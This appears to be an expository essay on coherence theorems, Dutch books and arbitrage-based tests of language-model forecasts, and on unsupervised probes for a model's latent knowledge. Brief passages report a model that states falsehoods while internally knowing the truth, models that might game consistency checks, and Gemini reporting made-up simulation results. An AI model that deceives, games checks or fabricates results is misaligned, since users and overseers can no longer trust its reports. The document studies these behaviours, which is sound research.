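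In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a single agent can represent a whole population only under strong restrictions. They require the representative agent's preferences to have the same structure as the population's, which is more than Wentworth's argument needs. A single agent can represent the Kelly bettors' market, because the market's price moves as one Bayesian's credence would.

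Wentworth's committee theorem covers only choices between certain outcomes. Wentworth conjectured that under uncertainty each member would have its own probabilities as well as its own utilities. If the conjecture is true, the committee may have no single credence. Nau proves a similar result without committees in *The shape of incomplete preferences*. Removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leaves a set of ways to represent the agent, each combining probabilities with utilities that can vary from state to state.

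Wentworth later changed his position, and in a reply to Thornley, which Petersen disputes, he and David Lorell argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the members of a committee could do better by signing a contract. Suppose Ana and Ben jointly own a cabin and would both prefer a farmhouse. A flat is Ana's favourite and Ben's least favourite. Somebody offers to swap the cabin for a flat, and later the flat for a farmhouse. Ben vetoes the first swap and Ana would veto the second, so they keep the cabin. If each had agreed beforehand to give up one veto, they would now have the farmhouse.

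When one offer is more likely than the other, Ana and Ben can each give up a veto with a chosen probability. They can set these probabilities so that the flat becomes no more likely and any increase in the farmhouse's probability comes from the cabin's. Contracts like this fill the gaps in a committee's preferences until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

The example works because Ana and Ben look only one swap ahead. If they compared whole plans, as Ida does, they would see that the two swaps lead to the farmhouse and accept both, even if they disagreed about how good the flat is. An agent that can't see ahead will miss the farmhouse without knowing it, so it has no reason to change.

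A training process, by contrast, compares results across many runs, so it can favour agents with a useful ranking even if the agents never notice the benefit. This seems to me the best case for Wentworth and Lorell's view.

This pressure depends on the offers being unbalanced, though. Suppose that in half of all training runs, an agent that takes the cottage can later swap it for the boat plus $100, and in the other half, an agent that keeps the boat can later swap it for the cottage plus $100. A short-sighted agent that keeps the boat with probability *p* misses a gain with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so neither ranking helps. If 60% of the runs are of the first kind, always taking the cottage lowers the probability of missing a gain to 0.4. Selection would then give the agent a preference for cottages only because offers that reward taking the cottage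 were more common in training.

### How hard selection pushes

The second step assumes that selection will remove whatever makes an agent exploitable. Bales doubts that removing it is usually worthwhile. Opportunities for exploitation are limited, since an opponent has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Coherent prices prevent Dutch books, but an opponent can still use fraud, force or better information.

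Immunity to exploitation also has drawbacks. An agent could put effort into understanding the stock market instead of removing its circular preferences. And if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation.

Bales points out that company boards face ruthless competition and still vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, a board made up of the three prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The example doesn't prove that boards lose money through such preferences, because they can refuse to reopen a decision, but competition has not removed the vulnerability.

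AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that must hold before an agent reforms itself. The agent must be able to detect the fault and change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to matter, and the agent must respond by becoming more consistent rather than by deciding that losing money is good.

Training can select against the fault under weaker conditions. The fault has to lower reward often enough to affect the score, and some small change to the network has to reduce the fault. An AI system that trains on long tasks and earns reward only for the final result will do worse if it spends its limited time repeating the same cycle of actions, whether or not it detects the repetition.

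Bales ends up with a weaker version of the argument, in which selection pushes agents towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk.

### Any behaviour maximises something

We might learn very little from even the full conclusion, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximiser if we give a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Bales notes that even someone who pays for each swap in a cycle of foods may have wanted a banana at one moment and a carrot at the next. Shah concludes that coherence without further assumptions doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, which roughly means working towards the same kinds of outcome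 in many different situations.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but argues that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Grace also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. In one example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then saves $1 by limiting the membership to evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could invent a utility function that this sequence maximises, but if the assistant's internal workings favour saving money and getting a better membership, it has a reason to change.

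This reply depends on preferences being more than a summary of behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, and the other can't agree on where to go. Both are staying put for now, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace expects reform to leave an agent with much the same aims and fewer conflicts between them. An agent that inconsistently values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing an elaborate sequence of swaps. It would then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively. Grace offers these as plausible guesses and admits that nobody knows how strong the force toward coherence is; humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

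Another way to avoid triviality is to decide in advance what counts as waste. Wentworth wants a theory that explains the sense in which a bacterium approximately maximises expected utility and a rock doesn't. If we judge both by how they use a resource such as energy, the claim that either one maximises utility can be false, which makes it informative. In training, the reward function is the standard, and a robot that only twitches will usually score badly.

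### Probabilities supplied and probabilities implied

Even if selection makes an agent act as if it had probabilities, when we model it as choosing between lotteries over entire states of the world, the person building the model supplies the probabilities, so they aren't necessarily the agent's. Wentworth and Edouard Harris discussed this in the comments on the 2021 essay. Wentworth had complained that researchers define utility over entire states of the world, although coherence theorems support utilities only over outcomes an agent can bet on. Harris suggested that we could still model the agent with lotteries over all those states. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in such lotteries "have to come from somewhere besides the coherence theorems themselves".

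By contrast, Wentworth used the example of options to buy the same stock at different prices. Suppose the interest rate is zero and the stock will end the month at $9, $10, $11 or $12. Options to buy it at $9, $10 and $11 cost $1.30, $0.50 and $0.10 respectively. A trader who buys the first and third and sells two of the second pays 1.30 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.10 = $0.40. This bundle pays $1 if the stock ends at $10 and nothing otherwise, so the prices imply a weight of 0.4 on $10. We can similarly work out an agent's weights from the trade-offs it accepts, though each weight will still combine how likely the agent thinks an outcome is with how much it values money in that outcome.

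Harris gave two reasons why this works for options. People who price them more accurately earn more immediately, and those who set the prices have survived many rounds of selection for higher returns. But Harris also noted that some selection involves no competition, such as training a neural network.

Without rivals looking for its mistakes, the network incurs losses only for those that training happens to expose. Suppose two programs learn to buy claims on whether a bridge will be open. The bridge is open 60% of the time, and every claim in training costs either 0.3 or 0.7.

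| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Most it will pay for "open" | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Most it will pay for "closed" | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Claims it buys at 0.3 | Both | Both |
| Claims it buys at 0.7 | Neither | Neither |

Both programs follow the best possible policy and earn the same reward in every training run. After training, a trader can sell the second program both claims at 0.65 each, collect 1.30 and pay out only 1.

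More varied training would help. If claims sometimes cost 0.62, the second program would buy "closed", lose 0.22 on average and learn to pay less. A network might also learn a simple rule, such as tracking how often the bridge is open, that makes its prices coherent even where training never tested them. Its coherence there would come from how it generalises, not from pressure against exploitation.

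Training also measures gains in units of reward, which can distort the prices. Suppose the programs trade in coupons, and a coupon is worth two points of reward when the bridge is open and one when it is closed. A perfectly trained program will then pay up to 0.75 coupons for the "open" claim, since (0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.75. The designer knows what the coupons are worth and can use this to recover 0.6, but an observer of Vera's prices might not be able to make the same correction. The designer's correction assumes that the network values outcomes as the reward function does. If the network has come to value something that accompanied reward in training, the designer will correct by the wrong amount.

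Even if the designer knows what the network values, its choices at prices of 0.3 and 0.7 are compatible with any credence between them. Bales makes the general point that we can predict nothing about an agent's behaviour from its utilities if its probabilities could be anything. We need a separate reason to expect particular probabilities, such as evidence that capable agents are well calibrated.

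Competition would supply some of the missing bets. A rival who gained from the second program's mistakes would have a reason to try prices such as 0.65, and could gain 0.30 each time until the program changed. Dragonevskiy's artificial trader is meant to do this in training. But prices of 0.5 and 0.5 would stop a rival who takes only sure profits just as well as prices of 0.6 and 0.4.

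## Language models as bookmakers: measuring the profit their forecasts allow

A language model will state a probability for almost any event a user asks about. A researcher can treat its answers to several related questions as prices at which it must buy or sell bets, then compute the largest profit those prices guarantee a trader.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model states probabilities *p*ᵢ for *n* events. Let the atoms be the most detailed outcomes that the events can tell apart, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A trader who buys *b*ᵢ claims on each event, with negative numbers for claims sold short, gains

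Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

in atom *j*. The trader wants the smallest of these gains to be as large as possible. Doubling every bet would double the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake, Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ|, to 1.

A computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is *z*, and the constraints are that the trader gains at least *z* in every atom. If the maximum is zero, the prices are coherent.

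The same number measures how far the prices are from coherence. It is the smallest amount d for which the prices can be made coherent by changing each one by at most d. The proof has four steps.

1. Let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, and let π(*i*) be the probability it gives to event *i*. The trader's expected gain under π is Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(π(*i*) − *p*ᵢ). This can't be lower than the gain in the worst atom, and it equals that gain if π puts all its weight there. So the trader's worst gain is the lowest expected gain under any π.

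2. We can therefore imagine an opponent who picks π to make the expected gain as small as possible. The expected gain is linear in the bets and linear in π, and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem implies that it makes no difference who chooses first, so let the opponent choose first.

3. Once π is fixed, the trader's best bet puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between π(*i*) and *p*ᵢ, buying if the price is too low and selling if it is too high. The expected gain is the size of that gap.

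4. The opponent picks the π that makes the largest gap smallest. The profit is therefore

min over π of maxᵢ |π(*i*) − *p*ᵢ|.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjoining range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. At these prices, a trader can buy a third of a claim on each range, sell a third of a claim on the combined range, and make 0.0111 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 each and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them consistent, and no set of smaller changes would do so.

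### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns because they could construct events whose logical relations they knew exactly. Their prompt gives a model 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock, each divided by the standard deviation of all 60. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The model gets each question in a new session. The sample covers two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, using many variations of the prompt.

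The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, ahead of much newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A trader betting against it could guarantee an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, and at least 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. Rounding to four decimal places could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average profit of 0.199. By the duality result, making its forecasts coherent for a typical stock-day would require changing at least one by about 20 percentage points.

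The models differed much less in accuracy than in the profit their forecasts allowed. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profits differed by a factor of almost 100. The rankings by accuracy and by profit still mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range partly because daily returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, the four ranges would have probabilities of about 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16. A program that ignored the 60 returns and based its answers on these four numbers would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. No trader could profit from its answers, so, like the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150%, it would get a perfect coherence score without learning anything from the data.

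The profit also depends on which events the researcher asks about. Adding questions cannot reduce it, because the trader can ignore the new ones. If the new questions concern a second stock and nothing links the two, the trader puts the whole stake on the stock whose prices allow more profit. Questions that link the stocks create further opportunities for profit. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about the two stocks' returns together, the average profit rose by 0.0024.

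To test whether the links between events mattered, and not just the number of questions, the researchers compared sets of eight events. In the linked sets, but not the others, four joint events add up exactly to one of the single-stock events. The linked sets allowed 0.0010 more profit than the others with two stocks, and 0.0021 more in a similar test with one stock over two days.

Profits from different sets of questions are also hard to compare because the profit per unit staked depends on the number of events as well as the total of their prices. The prices for Ash and Birch added up to 1.2 and allowed a profit of 0.1 per unit staked. If a model priced each of 20 mutually exclusive events at 0.06, the total would again be 1.2, but the trader would have to spread the stake over all 20 and would make only 0.01 per unit.

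### One conversation or many

A model's coherence also depends on what else is in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar added short remarks to the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention of a phone battery at 70%. Most of these remarks significantly increased the profit that the model's forecasts allowed, some of them roughly tenfold. The two remarks with the largest effects were that the user felt optimistic about the stock and that the user had a gut feeling the probability was around 70%.

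A user's optimism might conceivably be evidence about the stock, and a coherent forecaster who treated it that way would raise the probability of a gain and lower the probability of a loss by the same amount. If the optimism instead pulls every forecast a tenth of the way towards 0.7, an event at 0.3 moves to 0.34 while its complement stays at 0.7, and a trader can make 0.02 per unit staked by selling both.

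Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. Instructions to count those frequencies and adjust them by judgement made it much less coherent, as did a news headline about the company. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. The model's incoherence therefore comes mostly from how it responds to each wording rather than from chance.

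It almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt. What remained was about as large as rounding would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast for questions about world events. They used 30 scenarios of three kinds: an event and its negation, a series of increasingly strict thresholds, and two descriptions of the same event. When they asked each question in a separate chat, most models violated the rules in more than half the scenarios of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Nvidia's share price a higher chance of closing below $140 than below $150.

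When the researchers asked the questions one after another in the same chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. These rates count every violation equally, however small. The test of different descriptions also depends on how the researchers interpreted the questions. In one pair, they treat a court "blocking" a rule as equivalent to "striking it down", although a court can block a rule temporarily.

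Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. The results would also fit a shared representation that each new wording distorts. Coherence is also easier to achieve within one chat. A model that can see its earlier answer of 35% can subtract to get 65% for the opposite question, without using any information about Taiwan. In the stock experiment, it could estimate four probabilities and add combinations of them to get the other ten.

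### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues had already used arbitrage to test models on news and politics in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They check answers to small groups of related questions against ten rules, instead of using one linear program over all the answers.

They also measure profit differently. In their scheme, the model's forecasts are the opening prices of Hanson's logarithmic market maker with *b* = 1, so a trader who moves a price from *p* to *p*′ gains ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of *f* to an event and *g* to its negation. A trader moves the two prices to *r* and 1 − *r* and gains

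2 ln *r* − ln(*f*(1 − *g*)) if the event happens, and

2 ln(1 − *r*) − ln((1 − *f*)*g*) if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which gives

−2 ln(√(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*)).

The logarithmic measure is about 0.01 when a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. Paleka and colleagues use this value as the threshold for failing a check. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, the measure rises to 0.057, while Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure is higher for the second pair because an error of a few percentage points matters more when a forecast is close to zero.

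The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed each check on questions from forecasting websites. It also gives the correlation, across models and prompting methods, between the profit on each check and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
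|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" is within the limits that A and B set | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" is within the limits that A and B set | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
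| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals its average over whether B happens | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The check on conditional probabilities is the best guide to accuracy, while some other checks are useless or even misleading on one of the two sets of questions. Over all ten checks, the correlation between profit and Brier score is 0.62 for website questions and 0.49 for news questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which does not involve arbitrage, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Overall profit therefore predicts accuracy only a little better than general ability does, and few forecasters were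 tested.

Paleka and colleagues directly tested whether making a forecaster more coherent also makes it more accurate. They built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that runs on GPT-4o mini. It takes a question, generates related ones, and asks the model all of them. It then treats the answers as prices, calculates where a trader would move them, and returns the corrected answer to the original question. Repeating the procedure on its own output made the forecaster more coherent on the rules used in the procedure, but didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its coherence on other rules.

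This is consistent with the theorem that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves the total score whatever happens, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the forecasts in that total. Suppose the forecasts are 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. The trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the logarithmic score of the first forecast falls by 0.107 and that of the second rises by 0.117. The guaranteed improvement is only the difference of 0.01, and someone who asked just the original question may not get it.

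A forecaster could also pass some of the checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negations, rewordings and averages over B, but fails the rule for "B given A" because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues expect passing many different checks to be hard without a consistent model of the world, but they warn that a model trained on the checks might learn to exploit them. This risk applies to any training penalty built from such a measure.

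### Prices that should not drift

The last rule in the table is the martingale property, applied to news about B. Other researchers test it by observing how a model's predictions change as its prompt gets longer.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a half-complete drug trial. A model reads the results for 50 patients and predicts the next patient's result, either immediately or after inventing results for several more patients, one at a time. The invented results contain no new information, so the predictions made after inventing them should, on average, match the immediate one.

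The experiments used simulated coin flips instead of patients. After seeing 50 flips, most models kept a stable average while generating another 25, though GPT-4 often didn't. More of the models drifted when they generated 100. Drift in long runs is weaker evidence against Bayesian learning, because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. But with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted even over a shorter run.

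If a model's prediction starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 on average, a trader who buys at 0.5 and sells later makes 0.1 on average. This drift is not itself a Dutch book, because the trader can still lose on any particular run. To guarantee the profit, the trader would need the model to quote a price for its own later price, as a logical inductor does.

The drift may also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its previous answers. Its average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers, then settled. Starting the list of previous answers with five that the model had given separately removed most of the shift.

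Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Even the full property would not show that a model has an opinion about the question. A program that never reads the question can have the property exactly if it picks each answer with the frequency that answer has had so far. After A, A and B, it gives A a probability of 2/3. If it picks A again, that rises to 3/4, and if it picks B, it falls to 1/2. The expected probability after the next pick is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before it.

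Reasoning in words can also violate the property. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had models think through forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated how confident it sounded at each stage. If the models updated as Bayesians, nobody could predict the direction of a change from the earlier belief alone. But in 51 of 54 setups where a single model reasoned step by step, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On contested opinions, the average effect was about 0.10 per step, so a belief of 0.7 might typically rise to 0.72 and one of 0.3 might fall to 0.28.

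On forecasting questions, setups with larger effects had worse Brier scores. He and colleagues found no such relationship for the academic papers, and they attribute its absence to noise in the acceptance decisions. They measured only expressed confidence, so some of the effect could come from models that start with cautious language and drop it later, without changing what they would bet.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that these rules don't yet apply to many language models, because a model without perception has nothing that clearly counts as evidence. Filbry and colleagues avoid this difficulty by specifying everything in the prompt. They ask models to identify fictional proteins from laboratory measurements, given the initial probability of each protein and the chance of each result. After one measurement, the correct probability of the most likely protein was 0.967.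 Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first.

In a harder version of the test, no formula gives the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it could not run, reported made-up results, and gave one protein a probability of 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266. Current models can therefore update correctly if they have time and tools. But the experimenters supplied the starting probabilities and the meaning of the evidence, so the test shows that a model can calculate what someone with those assumptions should believe.

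### Which number is the model's own

A researcher can get a model's probability for a statement by asking it for a number or by reading the probabilities the network computes for "yes" and "no" as the next word of its answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tried both methods with Qwen3.8-27B on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. The sums were off by 0.122 on average for the probabilities the model stated and by 0.293 for its next-word probabilities.

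The errors also went in opposite directions, with the stated probabilities tending to add up to slightly more than 1 and the next-word probabilities to much less. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the next-word method rejected both the statement and its negation. Li and colleagues conclude that a language model has no single probability for an answer. A trader could make opposite bets against the same network, and different profits, depending on whether the prices came from its stated or its next-word probabilities.

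They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text. It missed by only 0.064, but that is still about five times what random variation between its answers would produce. When asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which applied, it gave them probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average.

Another approach is to check stated probabilities against decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate session, what they would do. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict who is ill.

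Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 0.3 probability of being ill and recommends treatment for half of them. Of the 100 it would treat, 40 turn out to be ill, compared with 20 of the others. In total, 60 of the 200 are ill, so the stated probability is perfectly calibrated. But the model's recommendations separate patients by risk, even though it gave them all the same probability.

Yamin and colleagues found differences of this kind in their diagnostic tasks, though they were small for the strongest models. The researchers also require the model's choices to shift consistently towards actions that suit a sick patient as its stated probability of illness rises. Neither test assumes anything about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against an unnecessary treatment.

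Because the tests are so general, they can rule out a stated probability as the model's belief but can't confirm it. Suppose a model treats patients whenever its real credence is above 0.4, but always states half that credence. It then treats patients whenever its stated probability is above 0.2. An honest model that gives more weight to missed diagnoses could state the same probabilities and make the same decisions. Both would pass, just as the two Veras quoted the same prices with different beliefs about the weather.

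## Consistency as a training signal: whose beliefs does it find?

Comparing a model's stated probabilities with its decisions can show that a stated probability isn't what the model believes, but it can't show what the model does believe. Some researchers have looked for the model's beliefs inside the network, assuming that these beliefs must obey the rules of probability. Their methods don't use labels (answers already marked as right or wrong), so they might work on questions that people can't check.

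### One trade and a penalty for doubt

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an early method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that a model trained to imitate or please people may output falsehoods even when its internal state contains the right answer.

They turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The network reads both, and they record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements and the average for all the "No" statements, so that the last word alone no longer tells the two apart. A small program called a probe then turns the activations for each statement into a number between 0 and 1. If these numbers are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training makes the average of the following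 loss as small as possible:

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is a no-arbitrage condition with a single trade. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so by buying or selling both claims a trader is certain to make the difference between their total price and 1. The first term is the square of that profit. (Andrews and Sarkar would report half the profit, because the trader stakes two units.)

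A probe could make the first term zero by answering 0.5 to everything. The second term penalises this, but it has nothing to do with arbitrage, since prices of 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent and still incur a loss of 0.09. The second term can even reward incoherence. A probe that had to give every statement the same number would minimise its loss by answering 0.4, which gives 0.20 instead of the 0.25 for 0.5, although a trader could then buy both claims for 0.8 and collect 1. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use a symmetrical version of the loss, which removes the bias towards low numbers. But 0.4 and 0.6 then give the same loss, which is still lower than the loss for 0.5.

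The loss also doesn't determine which answers are true, since a confident probe that reverses every answer gets the same loss. Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one. They note that conjunctions could in principle settle which reading is right, because "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when its prompt began with wrongly answered questions. The probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the right answers could still be recovered from the model's internal state.

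### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions perfectly satisfies the loss that Burns and colleagues proposed. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features of a network besides truth would satisfy it. For example, *p*⁺ can be 1 and *p*⁻ can be 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse otherwise. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, and truth can't achieve a lower loss.

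A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Subtracting both of the probe's numbers from 1, on any set of questions, doesn't change the symmetrical loss. For example, when 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, the trader's profit is still 0.1. The probe could therefore give any possible list of answers at the same loss.

The theorems don't show that a simple probe would learn any particular list. Which list it learns depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added one by ending film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They then trained probes on the language model Chinchilla to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes' accuracy on that task fell to chance, while many of them identified the random word every time.

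They then replaced the random word with a character's opinion, as in "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice sorted texts by topic and gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

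Farquhar and colleagues admit that in the second experiment a probe might only be detecting whether the same word appears twice. The third experiment is harder to explain that way, because the new texts contain no stated opinion to match. They also found that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction in which activations vary most and has no consistency condition, gave much the same answers as contrast-consistent search. The consistency condition therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results.

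### Two coherent speakers

More rules wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model has read many pages about homeopathy, some by sceptics and some by believers. Statement A is that homeopathic pills cure colds, and statement B is that they cure both colds and flu.

| Source of the prices | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own credences | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A believer whom the model can imitate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
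| An equal mixture of the two | 0.46 | 0.355 |
| The model for A, the believer for B | 0.02 | 0.70 |

B implies A, so B must not cost more than A. Only the last row breaks this rule. A trader can buy A for 0.02, sell B for 0.70 and keep at least 0.68. A no-arbitrage check can therefore detect a change of speaker between statements, a likely fault in a model trained on text by people who disagree. It can't identify which speaker's beliefs are the model's own. Anyone with coherent beliefs will also pass further checks on negations, alternatives and conditional probabilities.

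Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have this problem too. Predicting text from the internet requires some representation of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be roughly consistent.

Labels don't fully remove the ambiguity. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues used labelled questions to find a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They included prompts announcing that today was "opposite day", so that the direction would track the facts even when the expected reply was false. Then they gave the model conversations in which an AI talks about being conscious, or describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

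The direction still separated true from false answers about general science, but it reversed on questions related to the conversation. A script written by a different model had much the same effect, but a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the science labels couldn't have separated the model's credences from the role's, because the two agree about science. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed the model's own estimate, or the model may have no credences apart from those of the roles it plays.

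### Letting the model's predictions choose

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use what the model has already learned to choose among consistent answers. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels *y*ᵢ for a set of examples *x*ᵢ that give a high value of

*α* Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

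*P* is the probability that a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, assigns to a label given the other labels. The number *α* sets the weight of *P* relative to contradictions.

In one of their illustrations, the model labels four claims true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair should be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets, which favour honesty and cheating or lying and correct code, make the labels hard to predict from each other. The other two favour honesty and correct code or lying and cheating. The rules treat these two alike, but the model assigns a higher probability to the set favouring honesty and correct code because of how people use the word "harmless".

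The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting labels.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximisation | Training on supplied labels |
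|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The supplied labels are the reference answers in the first two tasks and individual annotators' judgements in the third. The method also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 79.7% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people, so it isn't limited to what human annotators can see.

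Removing the penalty for contradictions made only a moderate difference on the misconceptions task. On the task of choosing between replies, removing it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method's performance comes mostly from predictability, and that the consistency rule mainly prevents this uniform labeling.

They also compared their labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, and the model learned better from theirs. They suspect that the method's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. This evidence is indirect, but it is more relevant than the accuracy figures to the question of whose beliefs the labels reflect.

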